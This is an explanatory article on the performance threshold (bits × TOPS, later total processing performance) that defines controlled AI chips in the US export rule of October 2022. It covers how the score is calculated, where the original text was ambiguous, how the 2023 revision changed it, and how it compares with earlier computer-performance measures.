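# The performance threshold for controlled AI chips in the US export rule of October 2022

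## The October 2022 rule and the chips it covers

Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to export to China the most powerful chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set this requirement. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. It defined the chips by a technical threshold rather than by name. A chip needs a license if it can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on, is 4,800 or more.

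BIS announced the rule on October 7, 2022, in the press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The controls on chips took effect on October 21. The rule also restricted exports to China of equipment for making advanced chips, and those restrictions took effect on the day of the announcement.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) issued the text as an "interim final rule", which has legal force before the public has finished commenting on it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024) that BIS chose this form partly to prevent stockpiling.

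### The list entry and the license

US export law uses a catalogue called the Commerce Control List, in which every entry has a five-character code. As BIS explains in *Classify your item*, the first digit gives a broad category, the letter after it a product group, and the last three digits the specific entry. The rule created entry 3A090 for high-performance chips. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods, from components to finished equipment. To classify a product, an exporter can compare it with the entry's technical description, ask the manufacturer for the code, or ask BIS for an official classification. Exporters can send goods that fit no entry to most customers without a license.

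A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers and circuit boards that contain a 3A090 chip. A chip listed elsewhere, for instance because of its encryption functions, needs the same license if it reaches the same performance. BIS also added a much lower tier to an older entry, 3A991, for chips that reach either 8 trillion operations per second or 150 gigabytes per second. Chips in that tier need a license for Iran, Syria and North Korea, but the tier does not by itself create a license requirement for China.

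Under 3A090, the controlled destination is China, including Hong Kong. Anyone exporting such a chip there, sending it on from a third country, or transferring it within China must first apply to BIS for a license. The requirement also covers chips made in foreign factories that depend on certain American software, technology or equipment. In practice, it first affected two American chip designers, Nvidia and AMD. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis published in October 2022 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, cites a securities firm's estimate that Nvidia alone had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China.

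The license requirement allows BIS to approve sales of these chips, but BIS adopted a "presumption of denial" for reviewing applications. According to GAO, officials start from a refusal, and the applicant has to supply enough justification and evidence to change their decision. BIS expected the new chip and computer entries to add about 1,600 applications a year. CSIS nevertheless judged the policy a de facto ban that would stop sales even to an American company running a data center in China.

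BIS rewrote the threshold in 2023 to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and less advanced chips, in the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

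### The uses BIS wanted to prevent

In the preamble to the rule, BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous military systems, including those for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also cited the design and testing of weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS was also concerned that AI surveillance tools, which process huge amounts of data, were helping the Chinese authorities monitor and track citizens.

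BIS applied the license requirement to civilian buyers, such as Chinese online retailers, because of "military-civil fusion", a Chinese government strategy of removing the barriers between commercial research and the armed forces. Controls aimed only at military buyers also had a poor record. In 2015 the US government stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology. According to CSIS, shell companies kept supplying the university, which went on to build world-leading supercomputers with the newest Xeons.

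A control that applies to every buyer in a country has to distinguish between products. On the question of what BIS meant by AI, the *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), the text of a public briefing on the rule, states that the controls are based on a chip's technical parameters and are not tied to any definition of AI. Two figures from a data sheet therefore have to represent all the uses that worried BIS. How well they work as a proxy depends on what these chips compute.

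### Matrix multiplication and the chips built for it

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of many layers run in sequence. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another using a grid of stored numbers called weights or parameters. To produce one output, the chip multiplies each input by a separate weight and adds up the products. A layer with four inputs and eight outputs therefore has 32 weights, and one pass through it takes 32 multiplications and 24 additions.

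When many inputs go through a layer together, such as all the words of a long passage, they form a grid as well. The layer then multiplies one grid by another, which is called matrix multiplication. Other operations happen between these multiplications, but they account for little of the arithmetic. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (Austin et al., 2025), describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications".

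The cost is easy to work out. If the first matrix has M rows and K columns and the second has K rows and N columns, the result has M × N entries, and each entry takes K steps of multiplying and adding. Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* follows the usual convention of counting each such step as two operations, so the total is

2 × M × N × K operations.

Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows and columns takes about 1.1 trillion operations. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, it would finish the multiplication in about 1.1 milliseconds.

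No entry in the result depends on any other, so a chip can compute many at once. This suits the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to calculate the many points of an image in parallel. A GPU divides the result matrix into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a separate group of processing threads. Each group moves along the K dimension, loading a piece of both input matrices, multiplying the pieces and adding the products to a running total. Recent Nvidia GPUs also have dedicated matrix units, branded Tensor Cores, that do these multiplications much faster than the GPU's general-purpose units.

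Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) also have matrix units, and other companies make comparable chips under other names. "AI accelerator" is the common term for all of them. BIS wrote 3A090 to cover them all, and the notes to 3A090 list GPUs, TPUs, neural processors, programmable logic chips and custom-designed chips, among others.

### Number formats

Chips store numbers as binary digits, or bits, and the number of bits limits how precisely a number can be stored. Eight bits can represent 256 different values. Longer formats are usually "floating-point", which works like scientific notation, with some bits holding the leading digits and others the exponent.

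| Bit length | Usual name | Rough precision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8-bit integer (INT8) | 256 whole-number values |
| 16 | half precision (FP16) | 3 decimal digits |
| 32 | single precision (FP32) | 7 decimal digits |
| 64 | double precision (FP64) | 16 decimal digits |

Scientific simulation often needs the long formats because small rounding errors add up over millions of steps, so BIS defined a supercomputer, for a separate part of the rule, by its speed at 64 or 32 bits. Neural networks can use much less precise numbers. Developers commonly use 16-bit formats for them, including bfloat16, which trades some precision for a wider range, and often reduce a finished model's weights to 8 bits. Chips can also mix formats within one calculation, for instance by multiplying 16-bit inputs and keeping the running total in 32 bits.

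Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory, and a chip can process more of them per second. Google's TPU v5e reaches about 197 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and about twice that at 8 bits. A speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS, or teraFLOPS for floating-point numbers) is therefore hard to interpret without the bit length. To account for this, BIS multiplied the speed in TOPS by the bit length, so 300 TOPS at 16 bits and 600 TOPS at 8 bits both score 4,800.

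### Memory, links and clusters

An accelerator's compute units can hold only a little data at a time. The rest stays in memory chips, which in data-center products usually sit beside the processor in the same package. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between these chips and the processor. If it is too low, the compute units have to wait for data, however fast they are. The H100's memory bandwidth is about 3.35 terabytes (3,350 gigabytes) per second.

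Data moving between accelerators takes a different route from data moving between an accelerator and its main memory. Nvidia's GPUs exchange data within a server over NVLink, the company's own high-speed connection, and between servers over a network, which is normally slower. Traffic between accelerators counts toward the 600-gigabyte condition, but traffic to and from main memory does not, because BIS excluded transfers involving "volatile memories", which lose their contents when the power goes off.

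A chip can read a matrix from its own memory much faster than it can send the matrix to another chip. One of the 8,192-by-8,192 matrices from the earlier example takes up about 134 megabytes at 16 bits, and an H100 could read it from its own memory in about 0.04 milliseconds. The rule's limit of 600 gigabytes per second counts both directions, so a chip exactly at the limit, with its capacity split evenly, sends 300 gigabytes per second each way. It would need about 0.45 milliseconds to send the same matrix to a neighbor, which is eleven times as long and a sizable fraction of the time the multiplication takes.

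Chips have to exchange such data because large models do not fit on one chip, or would take far too long to run on it. *How To Scale Your Model* gives a simple example in which two chips multiply two matrices. Each chip stores half of each matrix and multiplies its halves, which yields a partial sum for every entry of the result. The chips must then send each other their partial sums and add them to get the answer. A model with many layers repeats this kind of exchange many times.

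A cluster is a large number of accelerators that work together in this way, in networked servers. The engineering notes *LLM training* describe a typical setup on Nvidia's DGX servers, each of which holds several GPUs. The GPUs within a server split individual layers among themselves, since NVLink is fast enough for the heavy traffic this causes. A group of 16 servers splits the model by depth, with each server handling some of the layers. Copies of this group then work on different portions of the data, which can bring the total to a thousand servers. CSIS read the 600-gigabyte condition as an attempt to target chips for such networked use and exempt those used in individual machines, such as game consoles.

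### Training and inference

Developers use accelerators for two jobs, training and inference. Training sets a model's weights. The chips run a batch of examples through the layers, measure how far the output is from the desired one, calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust all the weights slightly, then repeat with the next batch. Inference means using the finished model, with its weights fixed, to do something such as answer a question or recognize a face.

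Training and inference both consist mainly of matrix multiplication, but training needs about three times as much arithmetic per example. In the layers described above, inference takes one matrix multiplication, the forward pass. Training takes that one and two more of about the same size, which Nvidia lists as the calculation of gradients (the direction and size of the corrections) for the layer's inputs and for its weights. A large model also goes through an enormous number of examples in training. The copies of the model that learn from different data have to combine their corrections at every step, or they would diverge, and this adds to the traffic between chips.

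Inference needs to be fast because someone is usually waiting for the answer. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* describes latency, the delay before the answer arrives, as the new consideration once training is over. A small model can run on a single chip, while a large one may need several even to answer one user. The military and surveillance systems in BIS's preamble depend on both training and inference. A facial recognition system, for example, is trained once or occasionally, then runs inference on every camera image. 3A090 does not mention training or inference, and a chip above both limits needs a license whichever use the buyer intends.

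## How the bits × TOPS score is calculated

Exporters calculated the bits × TOPS score themselves from a chip's published specifications. For Nvidia's A100, the data-center chip that preceded the H100, a short calculation gives 4,992. But the 2022 text was so loosely worded that a strict reading could produce twice that figure, or far more. BIS replaced the calculation with a simpler formula in October 2023.

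### Four kinds of hardware

The Bureau of Industry and Security divided the scoring rule into four paragraphs, numbered 3A090.a.1 to a.4. A chip that reaches 4,800 under any of them meets the performance condition.

Paragraph a.1 covers digital processors that execute machine instructions, including CPUs and GPUs. It also covers the Tensor Cores in Nvidia's GPUs, because programs operate them through dedicated instructions. The exporter multiplies bit length by TOPS for each processor unit on the chip and adds up the results.

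Paragraph a.2 applies the same calculation to digital circuits that do not run instructions, such as thousands of multipliers wired into a fixed arrangement that data flows through. BIS called the basic element of such circuits a "primitive computational unit" and defined it very broadly, as a unit that contains zero or more adjustable weights, receives at least one input and produces at least one output. Its examples include artificial neurons, floating-point units and circuits that compute with light. The multipliers inside a GPU also fit the definition. To avoid counting the same hardware twice, BIS excluded from a.2 any unit that helps to execute the instructions already scored under a.1.

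Paragraph a.3 covers analog chips, which represent a number by a physical quantity such as a voltage. In one design, each weight is stored as the adjustable resistance of a component called a memristor. Applying an input voltage produces a current that represents the input multiplied by the weight, and the currents add up where the wires meet. A voltage has no bit length, so BIS told exporters to multiply the TOPS of analog units by 8. An analog chip therefore reaches the limit at 600 TOPS. The same factor applies to "multi-value" and "multi-level" units, whose elements can take more than two states.

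Under a.4, the exporter adds the three scores together. Suppose a chip has programmable processors that reach 100 TOPS at 16 bits, fixed digital circuits that reach 250 TOPS at 8 bits, and analog units that reach 150 TOPS. The partial scores are 1,600, 2,000 and 1,200. Each is far below the threshold of 4,800, but together they meet it exactly.

The score always refers to one chip. An older list entry for computers, 4A003, uses a measure called adjusted peak performance, and one commenter on the 2022 rule found the two hard to reconcile. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied, in the rule that revised the threshold, that the older measure describes the combined performance of several chips, while 3A090 and 4A090 depend on the performance of a single chip. Putting eight chips in a server therefore does not raise the score. A computer built from many chips below the threshold stays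 outside 4A090 however fast it is as a whole, although the separate controls on supercomputers may apply to it.

### Which speed counts

A chip's speed depends on what it is computing and how the speed is measured. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, their advertised speeds are higher than those they reach in data centers, and some chips run faster when many of the numbers are zero. BIS's technical notes to the entry specify which of these speeds to use.

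The exporter has to use the chip's theoretical maximum TOPS, with all processing elements working at once. BIS assumed this to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so nobody has to test the chip, and an official can check the score against a public document. Users rarely see such speeds in practice. Nvidia, for instance, calculates the A100's peak rates from its boost clock, a frequency the GPU reaches only when power and temperature allow.

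The theoretical maximum and the advertised maximum may differ. A manufacturer could publish a cautious figure, or publish none for the chip's fastest number format. BIS did not explain which value would apply in such cases.

A matrix unit may multiply two small matrices in response to one instruction. If this counted as one operation, the fastest AI chips would have very low scores, so BIS told exporters in the notes to count the "scalar constituents", meaning the individual calculations on single numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices counts as 128 operations by the usual convention (2 × 4 × 4 × 4).

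Many recent chips have two advertised speeds for each format because of a feature called sparsity. On the A100, developers can prune a model so that only two of every four neighboring weights differ from zero. The chip then stores the remaining weights in compressed form and skips the zeros. The A100's data sheet lists a speed of 312 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, or 624 teraFLOPS with sparsity (Nvidia, 2021). The score uses the lower figure because a note in the rule restricts it to dense matrices, in which the chip processes every number, even though the rule otherwise requires the highest advertised value. BIS did not give a reason, but only models whose weights follow the two-in-four pattern can use the sparse speed. Nvidia also writes that sparsity "more readily benefits" inference than training.

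If a chip handles several number formats, the exporter calculates a score for each and uses the highest. BIS illustrated this with 600 TOPS at 8 bits and 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits. Kendler (2022), in *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule*, gave only the second case, describing the threshold as 300 TOPS at 16 bits.

### The score of the A100

The A100 has a dense speed of 312 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, so its score is

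312 × 16 = 4,992.

At 8 bits, its speed is 624 TOPS, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. The table gives the results for the other formats. The speeds for 4-bit and 1-bit numbers come from Nvidia's (2020) presentation at Hot Chips, a conference on processor design.

| Number format on the A100 | Bit length | Dense speed (TOPS) | Bits × TOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point, Tensor Cores | 64 | 19.5 | 1,248 |
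| 32-bit floating point, general-purpose units | 32 | 19.5 | 624 |
| TF32, Tensor Cores | 32 | 156 | 4,992 |
| 16-bit floating point, Tensor Cores | 16 | 312 | 4,992 |
| 8-bit integer, Tensor Cores | 8 | 624 | 4,992 |
| 4-bit integer, Tensor Cores | 4 | 1,248 | 4,992 |
| Binary, Tensor Cores | 1 | 4,992 | 4,992 |

For the formats from TF32 down, the A100's Tensor Cores speed up in proportion as the numbers get shorter, so the score stays the same, at 4 percent above the limit. The A100 also exchanges data with other GPUs at 600 gigabytes per second, which reaches the rule's other limit, so it requires a license.

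The bit length of the TF32 format is ambiguous. Nvidia explained in a technical talk on the A100 that the Tensor Cores take in 32-bit numbers but shorten them to 19 bits before multiplying (one for the sign, eight for the exponent and ten for the leading digits). An exporter could therefore use a bit length of 32 or 19, and using 19 would lower the score for this format to 2,964. The choice doesn't change the A100's overall score, because the highest score counts and several other formats reach 4,992.

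### Whose bit length?

The calculation above uses the bit length of the numbers the chip multiplies, as descriptions of a chip's speed usually do. In the 2022 notes, however, BIS defined bit length as the highest bit length of any input or output of the operation.

The difference matters when a chip keeps its running total in a longer format than the numbers it multiplies. In the table that Nvidia showed at Hot Chips, the 16-bit speed of 312 teraFLOPS comes with a 32-bit total. If the total is an output of the operation, then the bit length is 32 and the A100 scores

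312 × 32 = 9,984.

The effect is larger for shorter formats, which also have 32-bit totals in Nvidia's table. The score would be 19,968 at 8 bits, 39,936 at 4 bits, and 159,744 for binary numbers. Since the highest score counts, the A100 would score about 33 times the limit because of a format that is rarely mentioned in descriptions of the chip.

BIS can hardly have intended this. In its own example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits are just enough to reach 4,800, and the same chip with 32-bit totals would score 19,200. But the example does not settle the matter, because it could describe operations whose results are no longer than their inputs. The A100 can also work this way. An Nvidia table in the company's developer forum thread *Theoretical TFLOPS for FP16, BF16 and TF32 for tensor and non-tensor* shows the chip reaching the same 312 teraFLOPS with a 16-bit total. In that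 mode the score is 4,992 on either reading, but the exporter would still have to report the higher score from the other mode.

Another possible answer comes from the instruction to break composite operations into single calculations. Half of the 312 trillion operations are multiplications of 16-bit numbers, and the other half are additions to a 32-bit total. Counting each half at its own length gives

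156 × 16 + 156 × 32 = 7,488.

The A100 is above the limit on all of these readings, but the choice of reading mattered for chips about half as fast. A GPU that reached 150 teraFLOPS on 16-bit inputs with 32-bit totals would score 2,400 if the bit length is taken from the inputs, and 4,800, exactly the limit, if it is taken from the totals.

### What is an operation?

The number of operations was also uncertain. For primitive computational units, the hardware described in paragraphs a.2 and a.3, BIS set the count at 2N − 1 operations each time a unit updates an output based on N inputs. Every adjustable weight in the unit counts as an input.

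A unit that multiplies 16 inputs by 16 weights and adds up the products (a dot product) performs 16 multiplications and 15 additions, or 31 operations. The formula also gives 31 if N is 16, but it gives 63 if the weights count as inputs too, making N 32. In that case, N − 1 would give the right number. Chipmakers would advertise 32 operations, because they normally count each step of multiplying and adding as two.

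An exporter who applied the note literally would therefore multiply the advertised speed of such a chip by 63/32, or nearly 2. With 16-bit numbers, the chip would reach the limit at about 152 teraFLOPS instead of 300. If the exporter also used the 32-bit length of the total instead of the 16-bit length of the inputs, the score would be almost four times the usual one.

The discrepancy can be larger for a unit that does only one multiplication at a time. Suppose the unit multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running total. If the total counts as an input, N is 3 and each step counts as five operations, whereas a data sheet would count two.

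This problem did not affect GPUs because they run instructions and fall under a.1. As a result, two chips that did the same arithmetic at the same speed could score differently depending on whether a program or fixed wiring controlled their multipliers. However, BIS gave no formula for counting operations under a.1.

At the October 2022 briefing, someone asked who at BIS could clarify the rule's new and undefined terms, and Kendler invited people to submit such questions as comments on the rule. In January 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents most of the US chip industry, wrote in *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023) that the rule was among the "most novel and complex" provisions in the export regulations. The association understood that BIS had shown the rule beforehand to its technical advisory committees, which bring in outside experts, but under a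 "highly irregular and compressed timeframe" that limited their usefulness. BIS later confirmed that it had consulted the committees and defended the haste on national security grounds.

BIS received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule and answered them in the 2023 rule. One commenter pointed out that the definition of TOPS relies on the word "operations", which BIS had not defined and which has no consistent meaning in the industry. Another found the calculations unclear and asked for a formula, or at least more detail on what to include. BIS agreed with both and acknowledged that the TOPS calculation was ambiguous.

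Another comment concerned the list of operations that count. BIS had included arithmetic on integers, floating-point numbers and fixed-point numbers, as well as "bit-manipulation" and "bitwise" operations, which shift, compare or combine individual binary digits. Almost any chip that handles data performs such operations. The commenter asked whether BIS meant every kind of data processing, and how to classify a component that exceeded the limits but was built for a device that directs network traffic, such as a router or switch.

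BIS replied that it had not intended the controls to apply to telecommunications equipment. It would not classify a router or switch as a computer, so 4A090 would not cover such a device even if it met the technical parameters. Some equipment could still fall under a different part of the list because of its encryption functions. The reply helped makers of network equipment, but it did not clarify which operations on bits to count for other products.

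Programmable logic chips raised a different difficulty because they leave the factory as a grid of logic blocks and connections, which the customer then configures into a circuit. One customer may turn the blocks into thousands of short multipliers, another into fewer long ones, and a third may use the chip only to route data. A commenter objected that these chips have no inherent ability to calculate or communicate, and asked for a practical manual or for the use of measures from older list entries. Entry 3A991, for example, describes programmable logic by its number of digital inputs and outputs, which is a fixed property of the hardware.

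BIS considered writing a practitioner's guide with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, but decided instead to rewrite 3A090 to simplify the calculation.

### The 2023 formula

The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the four scoring paragraphs with a quantity called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

"MacTOPS" is the theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. BIS defined such a computation as D = A × B + C, where C is usually the running total. The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The bit length is that of A or B, whichever is longer. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter calculates the TPP of each and adds them up.

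The A100 performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulate computations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is

2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992,

the same as before. BIS also kept the limit of 4,800 for the top tier of controlled chips, the preference for dense speeds, and the practice of using the highest advertised value and the highest-scoring format. It repeated its example of 600 trillion operations at 8 bits or 300 at 16, now adding that these correspond to 300 and 150 MacTOPS. TPP also served as the basis for a new measure, performance density, which divides it by the chip's area.

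The new definition of bit length eliminates the double score because the running total, which is C before the addition and D after it, does not affect the bit length. A GPU with 16-bit inputs has a bit length of 16 whether it keeps its totals in 16 bits or 32.

Removing the 2N − 1 rule also ends the dispute about counting operations. The unit with 16 inputs and 16 weights performs 16 multiply-accumulate computations, which count as 32 operations regardless of whether the weights are considered inputs or whether the unit runs instructions. Bit shifts and comparisons no longer add to the score because they are not multiply-accumulate computations. A network switch that only moves and inspects data therefore scores zero, so BIS can exclude it without a special explanation.

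BIS narrowed the range of hardware at the same time. The revised entry covers chips with one or more "digital processing units" and has no equivalent of the earlier paragraph that multiplied analog performance by 8. A purely analog chip therefore has no score under the text of the formula. However, BIS still lists in-memory processors among the chips that 3A090 includes, and some of these compute with analog signals.

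The improvement is smaller for programmable logic, because the answer still depends on how someone might configure the chip. But the exporter now has to establish only how fast the chip could multiply and accumulate, and can rely on the manufacturer's highest claim. BIS also did not settle the TF32 question. A reader can still take the inputs to the multiplication to be either the 32-bit numbers that enter the Tensor Core or the shortened ones that it multiplies.

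The factor of 2 has caused some confusion. Advertised speeds already include it, so the exporter must either halve them to get MacTOPS or leave out the 2. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a paper critical of hardware-based export controls, calculates the TPP of an Nvidia Ada-generation GPU. It labels the advertised 330.3 teraFLOPS as "MacTOPs" and multiplies them by 16 to get 5,284.8. The result is right because the calculation leaves out the 2, but a reader who relied on the label and applied the full formula would get 10,569.6.

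It is also unclear whether the instruction to add up all processing units covers more than the Tensor Cores. The A100 also has general-purpose units that reach 78 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, according to Nvidia. Counting these separately would add 1,248 points and bring the chip to 6,240. The 2022 text was equally unclear, since it also required exporters to aggregate over all processor units. Published calculations usually count only the Tensor Cores. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal that uses the formula to measure computing capacity, puts the H100 at 15,824, which is its dense Tensor Core speed of 989 teraFLOPS multiplied by 16. BIS retained TPP when it expanded 3A090 again in January 2025, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026).

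## Why operations are weighted by bit length

A chip works faster on numbers with fewer bits, so a limit on operations per second is ambiguous unless it specifies a bit length. If BIS had set a limit of 600 TOPS without specifying one, an exporter and an official could have disagreed about whether the A100 exceeded it, with the exporter citing 312 TOPS at 16 bits and the official citing 624 TOPS at 8 bits.

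If the rule counted a chip's highest unweighted speed in any format, the A100's speed would be 4,992 trillion operations per second, on one-bit numbers that few developers use. Another chip with equally fast 16-bit arithmetic but no one-bit mode would appear 16 times slower. Counting only one format, such as 16-bit numbers, would leave a chip that handles only 8-bit numbers with no speed to report, although it could run many models that have already been trained.

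Multiplying a chip's operations per second by bit length removes most of the difference between number formats. The A100 scores 4,992 in every format from TF32 down to one bit. It scores only 1,248 for 64-bit work, because it is 16 times slower than at 16 bits while the numbers are only four times as long.

BIS could draw on earlier measures of computer speed, which the US government had used for export control since the early 1990s. Those measures had accounted for the bit length of numbers in two ways that differed from the 2022 rule's.

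### Composite theoretical performance

From 1991 to 2006, exporters calculated a computer's "composite theoretical performance" (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The *Commerce Control List* (2001) sets out the method. For each arithmetic unit, the exporter found the rate of calculation R and multiplied it by an adjustment L for the word length WL, an older term for bit length:

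theoretical performance = R × L, where L = 1/3 + WL/96.

The weight L is 1 at 64 bits, 2/3 at 32 bits, 1/2 at 16 bits and 5/12 at 8 bits. Operations on shorter numbers therefore counted for less, but the weight could never fall below 1/3. If a chip's speed doubles each time the numbers get half as long, its score still rises as they shrink. If such a chip scores 1 at 64 bits, it scores 2 at 16 bits and 6 at 4 bits.

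The old formula had many other parts. Exporters divided the rate of integer additions by three. They counted the fastest unit in full and the others at 75 percent or less, with a further reduction for units that did not share memory and had links slower than 20 megabytes per second. In the 2022 rule, BIS instead made link speed a separate condition. The old method used a purely linear weight only for "special logic processors", which used none of the standard arithmetic or logic operations. For these, the exporter multiplied results per second by WL/64.

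By the early 2000s, ordinary PC processors had "multimedia extensions", instructions that perform several short operations at once. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), BIS wrote that counting these short operations overstated the scientific capability of such systems by as much as a factor of two. Machines built from cheap processors appeared too powerful compared with vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers and which BIS considered more important for national security.

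The computer industry also complained that MTOPS no longer reflected the technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. BIS had kept raising the limits, for instance from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in December 2003 (BIS, *High Performance Computer Update*, 2003). But raising the limit does not help if the score ranks computers in the wrong order.

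### Adjusted peak performance

In April 2006, BIS replaced CTP with "adjusted peak performance" (APP), measured in weighted teraFLOPS (WT). An exporter counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers with 64 bits or more:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ.

R is the peak 64-bit rate of each processor in the computer, in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, because vector machines came closer to their peak speed on the programs that mattered to the government. BIS works through examples in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). One core of an AMD Opteron, a common server processor at the time, does two operations per cycle at 2.6 billion cycles per second, so its peak rate is 0.0052 teraFLOPS and its rating is 0.00156 WT. A Cray supercomputer with 4,096 of these processors rates about 6.4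 WT, above the 0.75 WT limit that BIS set that year.

The table below shows the weight of an operation under each of the three measures, where a 64-bit floating-point operation counts as 1. The APP column leaves out the factor for vector processors.

| Bit length | Weight in CTP | Weight in APP | Weight in bits × TOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
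| 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.0625 |

Leaving out the short formats made sense for simulation, and BIS saw "no offsetting benefit to national security" in counting them. Sixteen years later, the short formats made chips fast at AI, and APP was nearly useless for finding such chips. A processor that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has an APP of zero, and so does a computer that contains ten thousand such processors.

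The A100 has a rating because Nvidia also built it for scientific work. Its Tensor Cores reach 19.5 teraFLOPS at 64 bits, which at a weight of 0.3 comes to 5.85 WT, not far below the Cray with its 4,096 processors. But the rating would be the same if the chip had no 16-bit arithmetic.

### One chip or a whole computer

When BIS introduced bits × TOPS in 2022, it kept the APP measure for computers under entry 4A003. One commenter found the two measures hard to reconcile, noting that 4A003 applied above 29 WT, a threshold soon to rise to 70, and estimating that the limit in 4A090 was about ten times higher. Nobody had explained which limit governed a license application for China.

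The factor of ten may come from comparing 300 trillion 16-bit operations with 29 trillion weighted 64-bit operations, which are not equivalent. A chip that reached the 2022 limit purely on 64-bit arithmetic would need 75 teraFLOPS. At the lower weight, that is 22.5 weighted teraFLOPS (WT), slightly below 29 WT.

The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that the new score rates one chip, while APP rates a whole computer. A server with eight A100s therefore has the same score as one A100 under the 2022 rule. To calculate APP under the practitioner's guide, exporters add up processors joined by proprietary high-performance networks, but not those joined by standard ones such as Ethernet. If Nvidia's NVLink counts as one of the proprietary networks, the server has an APP of 46.8 WT, above the limit of 29.

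BIS acknowledged that one product could exceed both limits, and in 2023 it added a paragraph to 4A003 for computers that reach the performance threshold in 4A090. Its reply settles which entry applies, but BIS did not mention the larger difference between the measures, which is that APP excludes operations in short number formats.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defined "supercomputer" in the 2022 rule to cover very large machines, including those built from many weaker chips. Under the rule, a supercomputer is a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 teraFLOPS) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a room 65 feet long and 64 feet wide with a 10-foot ceiling. Exporters need a license for certain listed goods if they know the goods will go into such a machine in China.

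The definition's two capacities, 100 petaflops at 64 bits and 200 petaflops at 32 bits, follow the same linear weighting, since teraflops multiplied by bit length comes to 6.4 million for both. BIS did not add the equivalent capacity of 400 petaflops at 16 bits, so a cluster of chips that are fast only in short formats may fall outside the definition. The number of A100s needed to meet the definition also depends on the format. About 5,130 reach the 64-bit capacity, while about 1,280 reach the 32-bit capacity if TF32 qualifies as single precision.

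### Circuit area and data traffic

A linear weight is not easy to justify by circuit area, because a circuit for multiplication, the most important operation in AI, takes up more than twice the area for 16-bit numbers as for 8-bit numbers. Long multiplication of two numbers with n binary digits produces n × n single-digit products, which the circuit then has to add up, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the number of products.

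To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit multiplies only their significant digits and adds their exponents. Half precision has 11 significant binary digits, including one that isn't stored, and double precision has 53. Multiplication therefore takes 121 single-digit products in half precision and 2,809 in double precision, about 23 times as many, although the format is only 4 times as long. This helps to explain why the A100's score drops at 64 bits.

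Nvidia's design priorities also affect the scores. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* describes 64-bit units as a lower-priority resource on the company's data-center chips, where 64-bit speed has taken at least two years to double, compared with 1.43 years for 16-bit speed. If a designer devoted more of the chip to 64-bit units, the scores at different bit lengths would be closer together.

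The linear weight fits data movement much better. A 16-bit number takes up twice as much memory as an 8-bit number and needs twice the capacity on every connection it crosses. The A100 provides some evidence that this matters. TF32 and half precision have the same number of significant digits, so they need multipliers of about the same size, yet the chip runs TF32 at half the speed. This is likely because TF32 numbers arrive as 32-bit values, so the Tensor Cores can take in only half as many at a time. On this view, bits × TOPS is a sensible measure of roughly how much data a chip's arithmetic units can take in per second, though this differs from the amount of useful work they do.

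### Usefulness for AI

A neural network needs the same number of multiplications whatever the number format. If a model gives equally good answers at 8 bits and at 16, an 8-bit operation is as useful as a 16-bit one but adds only half as much to the chip's score.

A chip with 300 TOPS at 16 bits and a chip with 600 TOPS at 8 bits and no support for longer formats are both exactly at the limit. If the first chip runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16, the second has twice its arithmetic speed for a company that runs a finished model at 8 bits. But the second chip may be worthless to a company whose training method needs 16 bits, so no fixed weighting can be right for both companies. Since developers often store a model's weights in fewer bits after training, the linear rule will tend to underrate chips specialized for inference.

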